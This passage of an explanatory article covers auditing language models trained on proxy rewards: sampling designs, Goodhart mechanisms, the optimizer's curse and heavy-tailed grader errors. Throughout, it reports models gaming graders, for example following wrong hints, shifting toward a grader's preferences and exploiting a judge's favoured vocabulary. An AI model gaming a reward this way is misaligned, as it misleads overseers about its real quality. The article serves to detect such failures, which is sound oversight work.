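# Auditing the highest-scoring outputs of a model trained on a proxy reward

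## What is being audited, and what are the three ways to choose the sample?

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader replaces a judgement that is too expensive to obtain millions of times, such as a physician's opinion of a medical answer. Where the grader and the physician would disagree, the model can learn to raise the score without improving the answer, which researchers call reward hacking. An auditor checks for this by paying for the expensive judgement on a small sample of outputs and comparing it with the automatic score. The budget might cover only a few hundred judgements when the model has produced millions of outputs, so the auditor has to decide which outputs to sample.

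Developers still report reward hacking in the documents they publish with recent frontier models (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). But Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that is true, failures have become rarer, and a small random sample will more often contain none.

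### Proxy reward, gold label and gap

The model under training is the policy. The proxy reward, U, is the automatic score that training or selection maximizes in place of true quality. It often comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. It can also come from a test suite, or from a language model that grades outputs against a checklist. The gold label, V, is a trusted and expensive judgement of an output's true quality, such as careful human grading or an exact checker. The gap is U minus V, so it is positive when the proxy overstates quality.

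*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) contains a very simple example. A policy answers multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. On those, U is 1 if the answer matches the hinted option, and V is 1 if it matches the correct option. When the hint is wrong, following it produces a gap (U − V) of 1, and answering correctly produces a gap of −1. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the same subtraction but averages its absolute value, which prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling but discards the sign an auditor needs to detect overstatement.

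Reinforcement learning raises U by changing the policy. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. KL divergence, measured here in nats, is how far either method has moved the distribution of outputs from that of the starting policy. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 10 for n = 60,000. OpenAI describes reaching around 10 nats by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as summarization, before true quality began to fall. But KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect.

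Gold labels are scarce because they are expensive, and measuring small effects takes many of them. Gao and his co-authors replaced human labelers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and trained smaller proxies on its labels. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran its gold judge only once every 20 training steps because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used three frontier models to judge each criterion, but still described the panel as a stronger reference, "not ground truth".

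Human judgement is also noisy. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluator METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written code patches mixed with human-written ones that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches. An exact checker, where one exists, avoids this noise. *Countdown-Code* (2026) has one and keeps it out of training entirely so that it can serve as an independent monitor.

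### Putting both scores on one scale

Subtracting V from U makes sense only if they share a scale, which by default they do not. A reward model learns from comparisons, so adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change its preferences. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's degree of confidence on held-out comparisons. This makes the starting policy's average gap zero by construction, so any later average gap is growth since the start.

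Another approach learns the conversion from gold labels. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a calibration curve, the average gold label at each proxy score, on a small labelled subset and use it to convert all the other scores. With gold labels on 5% of outputs, their method ordered pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time. But a curve fitted to one policy's outputs can fail on another's. When they applied the starting policy's curve to a deliberately unhelpful policy, it overstated quality by 0.31 on average.

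Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap, because a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve by a constant. A gap of 29 points early in training might therefore reflect only that bias. In their medical run, the gap grew from 29 to 44 points while the gold score rose, peaked and declined. A fixed bias cannot produce this pattern, but they concede that a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes could.

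### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy score also selects for favourable noise, so the scores of the selected items overstate their true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will on average play less well than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

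Extremal Goodhart is the failure that occurs when optimization reaches cases where the proxy's usual relation to quality no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a link between its readings and storm damage that held in ordinary weather fails in a hurricane. For reward models, Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

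In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, but this teaches the pupils nothing. Similarly, if informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. In a well-known, possibly apocryphal story, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do anything similar. That view is now out of date. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gave models opposing beliefs about what a grader prefers and measured how far their behaviour followed those beliefs. Apollo Research, whose staff worked on the study with OpenAI, reports an average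 shift towards the grader's preference of 33% for an unmodified model and 86% for a version trained to reward-hack.

The mechanism matters for choosing a sample because it determines how much one output reveals about another. If noise is the only cause, the gap changes smoothly with the score, so labels on middling outputs carry information about the best-scoring ones. If the proxy breaks above some score, labels on outputs below that score don't reveal the break.

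### Three audits of one pool

The table shows an invented pool of eight answers to a single prompt. Three reward models each score every answer out of ten. U is the average of the three scores, and the spread is the highest minus the lowest. The auditor can't see the last two columns and can get only m = 2 gold labels.

| Answer | Three scores | U | Spread | V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
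| B | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 10, 4, 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 6, 7, 5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| F | 1, 7, 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| G | 3, 4, 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a uniform audit, the auditor draws outputs with equal probability from a stated pool. Each answer here has an inclusion probability, its chance of receiving a label under the audit's design, of one in four. The estimated gap, averaged over all 28 possible pairs, equals the pool's true average gap of 0.75. The estimate from a single pair can range from −1 to 3.5, and 15 of the 28 pairs contain neither A nor C, the two answers that the proxy badly overrates.

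In a top-score audit, the auditor labels outputs mainly or only from the upper tail, the small share with the highest proxy scores. In a realistic pool that might be the top 1%; here it is A and B, whose average gap is 2. Auditors look there because optimization favors outputs with high proxy scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues from a theoretical model that errors among high-reward outputs cause most of the damage when a policy trains against a flawed proxy. METR's code review was in effect a top-score audit. Its proxy was a test suite that scored each patch only pass or fail, and nearly all the AI-written patches that the maintainers saw had passed.

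A disagreement audit checks the outputs whose scores differ most across the ensemble, in this case C and F, with an average gap of 1. The auditor hopes that separately trained reward models make different mistakes, so that a wide spread marks an output that at least one of them has scored wrongly. All three models overrate answer A equally, so this shared error causes no disagreement.

### Uniform over which outputs?

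A uniform audit is undefined until the auditor names the pool it samples from. Suppose the eight answers came from the starting policy, where the average gap is 0.75. If the pool is instead best-of-4 winners, then of the 70 ways to take four answers from the eight, A wins 35, B wins 20, C wins 10, D wins 4 and E wins 1, and the average gap among winners is 2.41. For best-of-8, the winner is always A and the gap is 4. The gap changes only because the pool does, since the answers and reward models are the same and the sampling is uniform each time. (OpenAI uses the same counting over subsets to estimate true quality at many values of n from one batch of outputs.) Because winners have already been selected for high scores, a uniform audit of them is close to a top-score audit of the starting policy.

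After reinforcement learning, the sample can also be drawn from the current policy's outputs, a pool that changes with every training step. Published failure rates are computed over different pools. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one rate over all the trained model's outputs and another over only those that the proxy scores above the earlier model's output for the same input. Mahmoud and colleagues narrow the pool to checklist criteria that, according to the training judge, the policy had newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint. In a medical run with a weak training judge, their panel unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% later.

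*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that an unsuitable pool can hide a judge's weakness at choosing between answers. Across 5,000 prompts with four answers each, a language-model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Much of that came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge's choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice.

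### What the labels are for

An auditor may only want to find failures. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and sorted them by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of the requirement. In about 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated or unsupported, and in the rest it accepted a loose match where the criterion required an exact one. Any sample that contains failures can produce a catalogue like this, even if the sample is unrepresentative. In the pool of eight, the auditor succeeds if the sample includes A or C.

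Each pool of outputs has one true average gap today, and estimating it accurately depends heavily on how the outputs were sampled. METR estimated that the test suite's pass rate was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rate, after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The maintainers had reviewed passing patches, so to get a figure for all patches, METR had to assume that they would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. Without such an assumption, an auditor has to weight the labels to correct for uneven sampling.

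Forecasting the gap under stronger optimization is harder because it concerns outputs that nobody has sampled yet. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the gold score using best-of-n up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so they could forecast only one of the two scores that make up the gap.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) illustrates how delicate such forecasts are. Suppose the proxy scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow bell curves, with correct answers scoring higher on average and incorrect ones varying more. Accuracy rises with n until the highest-scoring incorrect answers begin to outscore the best correct ones, and then it falls. The crossover comes near n = exp(a²/2b²), where a is the difference between the two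 averages and b is the difference between the two standard deviations. If a = 1, the crossover is at about 23 when b = 0.4 and about 270,000 when b = 0.2. In both cases, selection improves accuracy at n = 2.

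## Why should overstatement be largest among the highest scores?

Random grading mistakes are enough to cause regressional Goodhart, even if the model doesn't cheat and the grader has no systematic flaw. Upward and downward mistakes cancel over a whole pool of outputs, but not among the highest-scoring ones, because upward mistakes helped put those outputs at the top.

### From noise to a gap that grows with the score

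Let U = V + Z, where Z is the grader's error, so the gap U − V equals Z. Suppose V and Z are independent and normally distributed (bell curves), each with an average of zero, so that a score of zero is average. An auditor can see U but not V, and wants to know what Z to expect for a given U.

Guess that the error is some fixed fraction b of the score, and choose b so that the leftover part of the error, Z − bU, has no correlation with U. Since V and Z are independent, the covariance of Z with U is Var(Z), the variance of the noise, and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(Z). The right fraction is the first divided by the second. For jointly normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so the leftover part averages zero at every score. The expected gap at score u is therefore

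u · Var(Z) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

and the rest of the score is the expected gold value. Gao and colleagues prove the same formula for reward models. They also show that it holds approximately when V is normal and the noise has some other shape but stays within a narrow band.

When both variances are 1, half of any score is noise on average. The top 10% of outputs have an average score of 2.48 and an average gap of 1.24, and the top 1% have an average score of 3.77 and an average gap of 1.88. The average gap is 0 over the whole pool and −1.88 in the bottom 1%. In this example, the chance that an output has a positive gap equals its percentile rank by score, so the proxy overstates 99 in 100 outputs at the 99th percentile.

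The grader is still unbiased in the usual sense that, among outputs with any given gold value, the scores average that value. An auditor who could pick out the top 1% of outputs by gold value would find an average gap of zero between score and gold value. The overstatement appears only when outputs are selected by score, as in best-of-n and training.

A better proxy has less noise and a smaller gap among the highest scores. The table keeps Var(V) at 1 and varies the noise. Its second column shows the accuracy that developers usually report for a reward model, which is how often it gives the better of two outputs the higher score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same normal model to relate this accuracy to the ratio of the variances.

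| Var(Z) | Pairs ranked correctly | Mean score, top 1% | Mean gold value, top 1% | Mean gap, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 65% | 5.96 | 1.19 | 4.77 |

### What a large gap at the top does not show

The top outputs can be good even when their scores greatly overstate their quality. With both variances at 1, the average gold value is 0 in the pool, 1.24 in the top 10% and 1.88 in the top 1%. The average gold value rises by half a point with each extra point of score, however high the score. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, gold scores would always rise with proxy scores, so the declines they measured need another explanation, possibly heavy-tailed noise.

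The grader also doesn't become more erratic at high scores. The variance of the gap around its expected value is Var(V) · Var(Z) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)), which doesn't depend on u. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.71 at every score. Gold labels from a narrow band of scores at the top will scatter no more than those from an equally narrow band in the middle.

The absolute error averages about 1.9 in both the top 1% and the bottom 1%, against 0.56 for outputs with average scores. An auditor looking for grading errors of any kind could therefore check either end. At the bottom, the proxy underrates good answers, and optimization discards them. That reduces quality somewhat, but it doesn't fill the optimized model's output with answers that look better than they are.

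To detect reward hacking, an auditor therefore needs to compare the average gap in the top 1% with the gap that noise alone would produce there, which the auditor can estimate from labels on the rest of the pool. If the gap in the rest of the pool rises by half a point per point of score, an average gap of 1.9 in the top 1% would be expected from noise alone, while a gap of 3 would be a warning.

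### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if you always choose the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

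The curse weakens when the options really differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the result after finding a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the person picks the best of three options 73% of the time and still overestimates the value of the pick by 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported. A useful proxy reward can likewise pick good outputs and still overestimate their value.

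Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge of how much true values vary, then choosing by the adjusted estimates. In the example with equal variances, this means halving every score, which makes the expected gap zero at every score. The ranking stays the same, so best-of-n would return the same outputs. The regressional gap therefore depends partly on the proxy's scale. A reward model fitted to gold labels may already include some of this correction, because fitting tends to pull uncertain predictions toward the average.

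The correction can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives an example with boxes of coins. Nine boxes each held 45 coins, but their labels had large random errors, and the highest read 60. A tenth box was labeled 50 with almost no error, so it was the best choice. By the same reasoning, if a proxy scores one kind of answer less reliably than another, the less reliably scored kind will be overrepresented among the highest scores.

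Several 2026 papers apply the curse to choosing among models, prompts or outputs. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula that covers both Smith and Winkler's case and best-of-n. Let Z be the score and λ its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true quality. The selected item's expected gap is (1 − λ) · √Var(Z) times the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. If all the options are equally good, λ is 0 and the formula gives Smith and Winkler's 0.85 for three options. If true quality and error each have a variance of 1, λ is one half and the expected gap is 0.73 for best-of-4, 1.25 for best-of-16 and 1.66 for best-of-64.

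Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best if it beat the current one on a small set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final version's score on it exceeded its accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions the excess was 1 to 5 points, as expected, because a longer test has less noise. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the overstatement averaged 9.1 points, and their model of the effect implied 9.0. The agreement was looser in individual settings, which missed by as much as 6 points in either direction and had only a handful of changes each.

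Hu and Tang also show that a pass mark makes overstatement worse when most candidates are poor. A change that truly lowers performance by one standard deviation of the noise passes only if the error in its score more than offsets the loss. Among such changes that pass, the average error is 1.53 standard deviations. In one run in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the optimizer accepted only one edit, which had gained 0.8 points on the selection questions but lost 6.2 on the test.

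The bias can also make an update look worse than it is. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) considers a model chosen for its high score on some test items and then updated. If the developer measures the update on the same items, the baseline is the old model's lucky score, so an update with no true effect will on average appear to have no effect or to be slightly harmful.

The standard remedy in model selection is to judge the chosen model on fresh data. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that a validation score is unbiased for a single model fixed in advance, and lists methods that keep the data used for choosing separate from the data used for judging. This remedy does not work for a reward model that always gives the same output the same score. Its error on that output is fixed, so scoring the winner again repeats the error, and only a gold label can reveal it.

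### How optimization moves outputs into the upper tail

Best-of-n selects directly by score, keeping the highest-scoring of n candidates. An output's score rank r runs from 0 to 1, where 0.99 means that it outscores 99% of the starting policy's outputs for the same prompt. A candidate at rank r wins only if the other n − 1 candidates all rank lower, which has probability r^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could win, so the winner's rank has density n · r^(n−1). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) and other work on best-of-n use this density. The share of winners above rank r is 1 − r^n.

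The share of selected outputs above the 99th percentile is 1% for n = 1 by definition, 4% for n = 4, 15% for n = 16, 47% for n = 64 and 92% for n = 256. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Whether or Where?* that a defect in the top percentile can dominate the results of selection while barely changing any average over the whole pool. Accuracy on ordinary pairs of outputs is one such average.

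By the same arithmetic, someone who tests only small n can miss a defect. If the proxy fails in the top 0.1% of ranks, then 1.6% of best-of-16 winners come from that region, compared with 6% of best-of-64 winners and 63% of best-of-1,000 winners. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising quality curve beyond the number of candidates sampled.

Reinforcement learning reaches the tail by raising the probability of high-scoring outputs. A common objective is the average proxy reward U minus a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses, multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(βU) and rescales the results to sum to one. A weaker penalty makes β larger.

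In the example with both variances at 1, this reweighting shifts the bell curve of scores up by 2β without changing its width. The average gold value and the average gap each rise by β. The KL divergence is β², so the average gap equals its square root, which is 1 at 1 nat and about 3.2 at 10 nats. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats. Exponential reweighting at the same KL divergence would give a gap of 1.78, close to the 1.66 that best-of-64 produces.

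### Forecasting from the starting model's tail

For a single prompt, best-of-n and exponential reweighting both change an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Outputs with the same score therefore keep the same frequency relative to each other, so the mix of good and bad outputs at that score doesn't change, and neither does the average gap. In the earlier pool of eight answers, best-of-8 changes how often answer A appears compared with the starting policy, but its gap is 4 in both cases.

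The optimized policy's average gap is therefore the starting policy's gap curve, averaged over the new distribution of scores. For best-of-n, we multiply the average gap at rank r by n · r^(n−1) and integrate over all ranks. Gui and colleagues write the same identity for the gold value and note that one labelled pool is enough to calculate the result for every n up to the pool's size. For exponential reweighting, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an equivalent rule: the average of any property of an output changes by the property's covariance with exp(βU) under the starting policy, divided by the average of exp(βU). For the gap, this implies that optimization raises overstatement exactly when outputs with larger gaps tend to have larger values of exp(βU).

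An auditor could roughly forecast the average gap among best-of-64 winners by dividing outputs into three bands by rank. With both variances at 1, the average gap is −0.14 in the bottom 90% of outputs, 1.17 between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 1.88 in the top 1%. Best-of-64 draws 0.1% of its winners from the first band, 52% from the second and 47% from the third, which gives a forecast of 1.51. The true figure is 1.66. The forecast is low because winners tend to rank near the top of their band, and narrower bands would fix this. Getting enough labels in the top 1% is harder. A uniform audit with m = 200 puts about two labels there, and they would carry nearly half the weight in the forecast.

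*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) tested forecasts of this kind for gold value on texts that several people had rated. It approximated the gain in human-rated quality as A√KL + B · KL, where A measures how strongly quality rises with the score and B measures how the gain starts to bend as weight shifts toward high scores. In the normal example, A is 1 and B is 0. The paper estimated both numbers on 30% of the texts and predicted the effect of reweighting the other 70%. The forecast was more accurate than one that used A alone. However, the test covered only very weak optimization, with a KL of at most 0.1 nats, while even best-of-4 reaches 0.6.

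The property holds for each prompt separately but can fail when prompts are pooled. Suppose a score of 8 is ordinary on an easy prompt, where such answers have a gap of 0, and exceptional on a hard prompt, where they have a gap of 3. If the starting pool contains equal numbers of 8s from the two prompts, the average gap at that score is 1.5. Best-of-n discards most of the easy prompt's 8s and keeps most of the hard prompt's, so the average gap rises toward 3. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking outputs within each prompt and then averaging over prompts. This works because an output of a given rank has the same chance of being selected by best-of-n on every prompt.

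### Why reinforcement learning can break the forecast

The gap curve may be the same for both policies and still be useless if the optimized policy's outputs score higher than the labelled ones. In the normal example with β = 3, the predicted average gap is 3. Suppose the starting policy also produces an exploit, with a gold value of 0 and a score of 10, once in a billion attempts. Exponential reweighting makes the exploit 57% of the optimized policy's outputs and raises the average gap to 7. The expected gap at each score is still the same under both policies, but a sample of a million outputs from the starting policy would miss the exploit 99.9% of the time.

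Best-of-64 would return that exploit about once in 16 million prompts. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that best-of-n can return only what the starting policy samples, while training can turn very unlikely behaviour into behaviour the model readily produces and reuses across inputs. Each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so outputs that were once in the extreme tail become ordinary, and the next step explores beyond them.

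Training also doesn't reweight outputs by score alone, because each update changes parameters that affect many outputs. If long answers earn high scores, an update may make all long answers more likely, including poor ones that scored no better than some short answers that became less likely. The mix of outputs at a given score then changes, so the old gap curve no longer applies. Wahi reports a related failure in a production system where an optimizer rewrote the prompt. The share of explanations that a judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used vocabulary the judge favored. Precision at identifying defects did not change, so a pass from that judge presumably became weaker evidence of quality.

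Some direct evidence indicates that trained policies depart from the reweighting formula. Choi and colleagues trained a model by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Quality, as scored by a separate fixed reward model, rose only about half as much as reweighting predicted at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap at first, and later reached a higher peak in gold score. If the gap rose linearly with proxy score and both methods reweighted by score alone, equal average scores would have meant equal average gaps. The gaps differed, so at least one of those conditions failed.

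Transfer can also fail without any training against the proxy, as with the deliberately unhelpful policy described earlier. On a coding benchmark with gold labels from unit tests, Landesberg and Narayan found that the starting policy's calibration curve failed for two policies. One was the same model as the judge, which may have favoured its own style. The other put 31% of its outputs below the 10th percentile of the starting policy's scores, where the curve was fitted to few labels.

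All of these failures can occur without noise in the grader. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the historical data are noiseless and come from randomly assigned treatments, and the fitted model is accurate and calibrated on them. The model still has the wrong shape, and it recommends the most extreme treatment. It predicts an outcome comparable to the best achievable, but the actual outcome is zero. The regression formula would have predicted no gap between the predicted and actual outcomes, since Var(Z) was zero.

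## Does the gap at the top follow the regressional prediction in practice?

In the normal model, gold values keep rising with the score, so the gap grows by less than one point for each additional point of score. If gold values level off, the gap grows by one point, and if they fall, it grows by more than one. Experiments have produced all three patterns. The pattern depends largely on how often the grader makes very large errors and on which outputs it makes them.

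### Gold scores that rise and then fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the decline. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those comparisons. They optimized against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, with n up to 60,000 in one test. Gold scores rose and then fell, while proxy scores kept rising.

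Let x be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves that they fitted to the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, are

x(α − γx) for best-of-n, and

x(α − γ log x) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and γ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at x = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at x = exp(α/γ − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that value. In the normal example with both variances equal to 1, exponential reweighting gives a gold value of exactly x, so α is 1, γ is 0 and there is no peak.

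Gao and colleagues interpret α and γ as measures of different failures. Proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to x, and the difference between their growth rate and α produces a steadily widening gap, as regressional Goodhart predicts. The γ term is a loss that eventually outgrows the gain. They attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization moved outputs outside the range the proxies were trained on.

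They argue largely by elimination. Normal noise can't produce a decline, they expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart, and they had ruled out adversarial Goodhart. Noise with some other distribution could still explain the decline. Larger proxies had a smaller γ, which fits the idea that larger proxies handle unfamiliar outputs better.

The size of the policy mattered much less. Against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap and reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning widened the gap, because it raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score. The paper warns that reward models' errors may be correlated, so results with a reward model as the gold judge may not carry over to human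 judges.

### Why very large errors matter

Suppose half the answers in a pool are correct (V = 1) and half are incorrect (V = 0), and the grader's score is V plus a random error that averages zero. If an answer scores 10, either it is correct and the error was 9, or it is incorrect and the error was 10. The chance that it is correct therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. Gui and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general formula. The table applies the same reasoning to four kinds of error.

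| Grading error | Correct at score 2 | Correct at score 5 | Correct at score 10 | Correct at score 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 52% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 on correct answers and 1.5 on incorrect ones | 69% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

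A normal error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than one of 9, so a score of 10 almost guarantees a correct answer. Laplace errors become 2.7 times rarer with each extra point, so a score of 50 is no better evidence of a correct answer than a score of 2. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so an error of 50 is barely rarer than one of 49, and the chance of a correct answer falls back toward the pool's 50% as scores rise. In the last row, the errors are normal but the grader is less consistent on incorrect answers, so incorrect answers receive almost all the extreme scores.

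The first row also shows a problem with testing for reward hacking by comparing the gap at the top with a trend from the rest of the pool. Near the middle of the pool, the gap grows by 0.75 points per point of score. Extending this trend to a score of 5 predicts a gap of 3.4, but the actual gap is 4.0 because V cannot exceed 1. An auditor could mistake the excess for reward hacking, even though 99% of the answers with that score are correct. When quality has an upper limit, it is safer to judge by the gold value at each score than by how fast the gap grows.

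### When quality has no upper limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how the average gold value of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. They assume that the error is independent of the gold value. In their first case, the gold value has no upper limit, and as t grows, the probability that the error exceeds t + 1 becomes vanishingly small relative to the probability that it exceeds t. Normal errors meet this tail condition. Under these conditions, the average gold value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

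In the second case, the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single error does. This happens when a huge total almost always comes from one huge error rather than two fairly large ones. If the gold value's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's, the average gold value of the outputs kept falls back to the average of the whole pool, so selection keeps raising scores but no longer improves quality. Laplace errors meet neither condition.

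Heavy tails also make KL divergence a poor warning signal. Suppose one output in a billion scores above 1,000, and training raises the share of such outputs to one in a thousand. The average proxy score rises by at least about one point, but the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats, compared with about 0.6 for best-of-4. A uniform audit with m = 200 would include none of these outputs 82% of the time.

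Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers also searched for sequences that Starling scored highly. The Llama model was so unlikely to write the best one that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence, and would raise the model's average score by less than 0.03.

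This evidence is reassuring but limited. The researchers measured the tail of the score, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. They could also search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, gold scores should not have fallen in OpenAI's experiment. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depended on quality, though they say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. In their example, the gold value V is normal with a variance of 1. The grader makes normal errors with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and no errors otherwise. The errors average zero at every gold value, yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from outputs with V between −1 and 1, whose average gold value is 0.

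This explanation is compatible with extremal Goodhart. If a proxy overrates bad outputs of an unfamiliar kind, its errors depend on quality. Neither paper directly tests whether such errors caused the decline.

### When quality has an upper limit

Many gold labels have a maximum, such as a pass on a set of tests. Gui and colleagues prove what best-of-n converges to as n grows when gold values lie between fixed limits and errors are independent of those values.

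With normal errors, the average gold value of the winners keeps rising toward the best possible value, but slowly, because the highest of n normal errors grows only like √(log n). With Laplace errors, it levels off above the pool's average, and more samples then stop helping. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the pool's average, so if any n beats random choice, some finite n is best, and it can be small. If half the answers are correct and the errors follow Student's t distribution, the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five.

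They also show that if the error is independent and its density is log-concave, the gold value never falls as the score rises, whatever the mix of good and bad outputs. Log-concave means that each extra point of error shrinks the density by at least as large a factor as the point before. Normal and Laplace errors both qualify. If the density of an independent error is not log-concave, some mix of two quality levels makes the gold value fall somewhere as the score rises.

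These results require the errors to be independent of quality. If errors are normal but their spread depends on quality, the most extreme scores come from the quality level with the widest spread. When that level is the worst one, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random as n grows. The same mechanism drives Kwa and colleagues' example, except that the middling outputs have the noisiest scores.

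### Correct answers against incorrect ones

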